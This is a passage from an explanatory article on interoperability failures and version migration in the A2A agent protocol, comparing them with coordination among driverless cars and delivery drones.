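- **Long jobs failed at exactly 60 seconds.** The client kept a single request open until the job finished, but a gateway between the agents closed any connection that was silent for a minute. Sending regular progress updates fixed it.
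- **Errors disappeared.** When a remote agent failed, the software sometimes dropped the error because it contained no text for the model to read. The assistant received nothing and answered from whatever it already had. After Eon turned errors into text, the assistant kept mentioning one old failure in later answers, so the developers had to tell it to try again.
- **Conversations grew too long.** A remote agent stores the history of a conversation and eventually runs out of room. One conversation worked for twenty minutes before it began to fail, and the cause looked like a fault in Eon's own software. Eon now starts a new conversation on the remote side when necessary.

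The second problem is the most worrying because the assistant did not detect that it had received nothing, and gave a confident but unsupported answer. A collision avoidance system that receives nothing from the other aircraft still has its own measurements, and its designers planned for that case.

Schifter would choose A2A again, but concludes that adopting it "added failure modes rather than removing them". This is the experience of one company, Eon, which built two of the three kinds of remote agent itself. Agents built by strangers would presumably cause more trouble, because Eon could not change both sides to fix a problem.

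### When version 0.3 meets version 1.0

A2A has already gone through a transition like the ones in aviation. Version 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026, changed the format of cards and messages so much that agents using it cannot directly read version 0.3. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, lists many of the differences.

| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
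|---|---|---|
| Address on the card | One address in a field of its own | A list of addresses, each with its protocol version |
| Sender of a client's message | user | ROLE_USER |
| Text in a message | Carries a label saying that its kind is text | Carries no label, since the field's name identifies it |
| Finished task | completed | TASK_STATE_COMPLETED |
| Command to send a message | message/send | SendMessage |

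Most of these changes are arbitrary, in that either spelling of "completed", for example, would work if everyone used it. The table below shows what happens when a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data, receives each format untranslated.

| | Parser for 0.3 | Parser for 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Message in 0.3 format** | Reads it | Does not recognise the sender's role and finds a label it has no use for |
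| **Message in 1.0 format** | Cannot find the label that identifies each part | Reads it |

A strict parser would reject an unrecognized message, but a more tolerant one might cause a worse failure. An old client that waits for the word "completed" and ignores unrecognized states could wait indefinitely for a task that has already finished.

To prevent this, a client using version 1.0 must state its version with every request. The remote agent must then follow that version's rules, or return an error if it does not support them. If a request gives no version, the agent treats it as 0.3, because old clients may not send one. The agent will therefore also treat a new client as old if its developer forgets to include the version.

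*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports a test of every combination of old and new clients and servers (the programs through which remote agents receive work). The test used two clients and three servers, and one of the new servers ran in a compatibility mode that handles both the old and new formats.

| | Server 0.3 | Server 1.0, default settings | Server 1.0, compatibility on |
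|---|---|---|---|
| **Client 0.3** | Works | Fails | Works |
| **Client 1.0** | Works | Works | Works |

The new client translates for old servers automatically, but the new server translates for old clients only if its developer changes a setting and lists both versions on the card. The only combination that fails is therefore an old client with a server whose developer upgraded it and changed nothing else.

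The old client downloads the new card, does not find the address where it used to be, and stops before sending the request that would have produced the version error. Ghumare's guide says that such a client does get the error. Both accounts could be right, because a client that has kept a copy of the old card may still send the request. Google's Gemini Enterprise stores copies of cards, so its administrators have to update them after an upgrade.

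The results suggest a safe order for upgrades. Let c be the share of clients that have version 1.0, and s the share of servers that have moved to 1.0 with the default settings. If clients and servers meet at random, the share of meetings that fail is

(1 − c)s

If half the clients and half the servers have upgraded, a quarter of meetings fail, but none fail if every client upgrades before any server does. A single company can arrange this for its own agents, but it is much harder across companies, where nobody controls the order and many agents act as both client and server. Switching on compatibility is more practical because it works whether or not the other side has upgraded.

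In this simple test, the remote agent only returned a greeting, and both sides used the project's own Python software. The test did not cover long tasks or agents whose developers had written their own version of the protocol. The failure it found was obvious because the old client stopped with an error, which is much safer than misreading an instruction and carrying on.

### How far the upgrade has got

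Software for building A2A agents has been moving to version 1.0 of the specification at different speeds. The project maintains kits in six programming languages, and the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, more than four months after the specification did. Microsoft has moved its Agent Framework to the new version and warns developers that the change breaks existing client and server code. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, lists version 0.3.0 in the upgrade requirements for its A2A connector. Eon was still using version 0.3 in August 2026.

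*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a page in a directory of online services, counts 421 providers that publish an agent card, of which 258 (61%) conform to version 1.0.0. This count contradicts the page's claim that most published cards "are not actually A2A". Some of the other 163 cards may be valid under version 0.3, since a valid old card would not have the new list of addresses.

Nobody can set a deadline for agents on the internet the way Europe did for TCAS II. Version 0.3 will probably stay in use as long as enough developers find it worth supporting.

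### Who uses A2A and who runs it

In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also manages the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Ghumare dates the move to 17 August. The official announcement, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), followed on 27 August. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the foundation's top-tier members, so the largest developers have a common place to discuss changes. Membership does not require them to use A2A in their own products.

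The announcement says that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that companies use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services.

According to an image caption in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, an explainer by Rijo (2026), only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. This is weak evidence because the caption does not name the firms or define what counts as using the protocol. The figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the count of 150 backers, because a company can support a standard, or sell tools for it, without its own agents using it.

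None of these figures measures how often agents from different companies work together or how often they fail, which matters most for compatibility. An agent card shows that an agent is available to outsiders, but not whether any have used it.

### Other standards for agents

A2A has plenty of company. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several other standards, many of which do different jobs.

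| Standard | Origin | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic | Connecting an agent to tools and data |
| Agentic Resource Discovery | Authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face | Finding services that agents can use |
| AGNTCY | Cisco, now the Linux Foundation | Finding and identifying agents |
| Agent Client Protocol | – | Connecting coding agents to programming software |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Commerce through agents |
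| Agent Transport Protocol | A proposal | Carrying agents' messages without HTTP, the web's usual method |

Some protocols even share an abbreviation. "ACP" can mean the Agent Client Protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol or IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A in August 2025. The merger is a hopeful sign because it combined two rival ways of handing over work. Discovery is more divided, and an owner who wants other agents to find its own may have to describe it in several formats. Branscombe quotes an analyst who calls the situation "a land grab".

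In the newest effort, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Notion published an open letter on 7 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft Form Consortium to Make AI Agents Interoperable*, reports that the group calls itself Interoperable Context. It wants customers to be able to move the instructions, skills and documents their agents rely on from one company's product to another's. The founders promise to build on MCP, A2A and other existing standards, and to develop new ones together where none exist.

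So far the letter is only a statement of intent, with no specification, timetable or governing body. It also allows companies to keep memories and chat histories private, although Notion's founder named memories among the things agents should be able to share. Better sharing of context could prevent some misunderstandings, such as the one about "active customer", but two agents with the same documents can still make incompatible changes to them.

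### Driverless cars

Software agents can often repeat a failed request, but cars have to coordinate their movements on the spot, usually without exchanging messages. In 2024, people filmed two Waymo cars each waiting for the other at a narrow passage, so a shared developer doesn't guarantee compatibility. Copies of the same software may even be especially prone to such standoffs, since they tend to wait for the same length of time and then do the same thing.

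Cars can stop, so unlike aircraft they have time to settle which goes first by repeated random choices. Every few seconds, each car could decide at random whether to move, and if both start, they can stop and try again. Waymo could also use vehicle numbers to decide which of its cars goes first, since it controls both.

Neither solution fully applies to cars from different companies. These cars may break a tie by accident, because one waits longer than the other, but they may also misinterpret each other's movements. If one company's car creeps forward to claim the passage and another's creeps forward to get a better view, the first may treat the second's movement as a competing claim.

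Waymo's is the only deployed system in which Hayler and colleagues say this tie-breaking problem has appeared. The filmed encounter therefore shows that the problem is real, but not how common it is or whether pairs of cars running different companies' software handle it better or worse. Crash statistics are unlikely to answer those questions. American companies have to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but a standoff in which two cars block each other is not a crash. A useful record would also have to include standoffs and hesitations, and identify the software in both cars.

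### Delivery drones

Drone operators can settle many conflicts before take-off. In July 2024 the FAA authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly drones beyond their pilots' sight in the same airspace around Dallas. The companies keep the drones apart by sharing planned routes through software services.

ASTM F3548, the technical standard for such exchanges, has a rule about whose plan prevails, which A2A's basic operations lack. An operator describes each flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. If a new plan overlaps one with higher priority, the new plan has to change. If the two have equal priority, the earlier plan normally stands.

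Suppose one company has reserved a block of airspace from 10:00 to 10:05, and another wants to cross it at 10:03. The second company can route its drone around the block or wait until the first drone has left. It does not need to negotiate with the first company or know how the other drone navigates.

The standard also deals with operators that file at almost the same moment. Every plan has a version code that changes whenever the plan does. To file a new plan, an operator's software must supply the current codes of all the plans in the area, which proves that it has retrieved them. If two operators try to reserve the same empty block, the shared directory breaks the tie, much as transponder addresses do for two airliners. It accepts one plan, which makes the other operator's list of codes out of date, so it rejects the other plan and that operator's software has to check the area again.

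The same method could be used for shared files, with software agents required to prove that they have read the latest version of a file before changing it. In the earlier example, the second coding agent would then have discovered that the function had been renamed, provided the check covered the whole program and not just the file it was editing.

Sharing plans gives an operator a reason to reserve more airspace than it needs, and to do so early. A drone that strays from its plan, or an aircraft that never filed one, can still cause a conflict that only a system on board can resolve. The Dallas authorisation shows that the FAA considered the arrangement safe enough to use. Judging how well it works would require records of how often plans overlapped, how often drones left their reserved blocks and how close drones came to one another.
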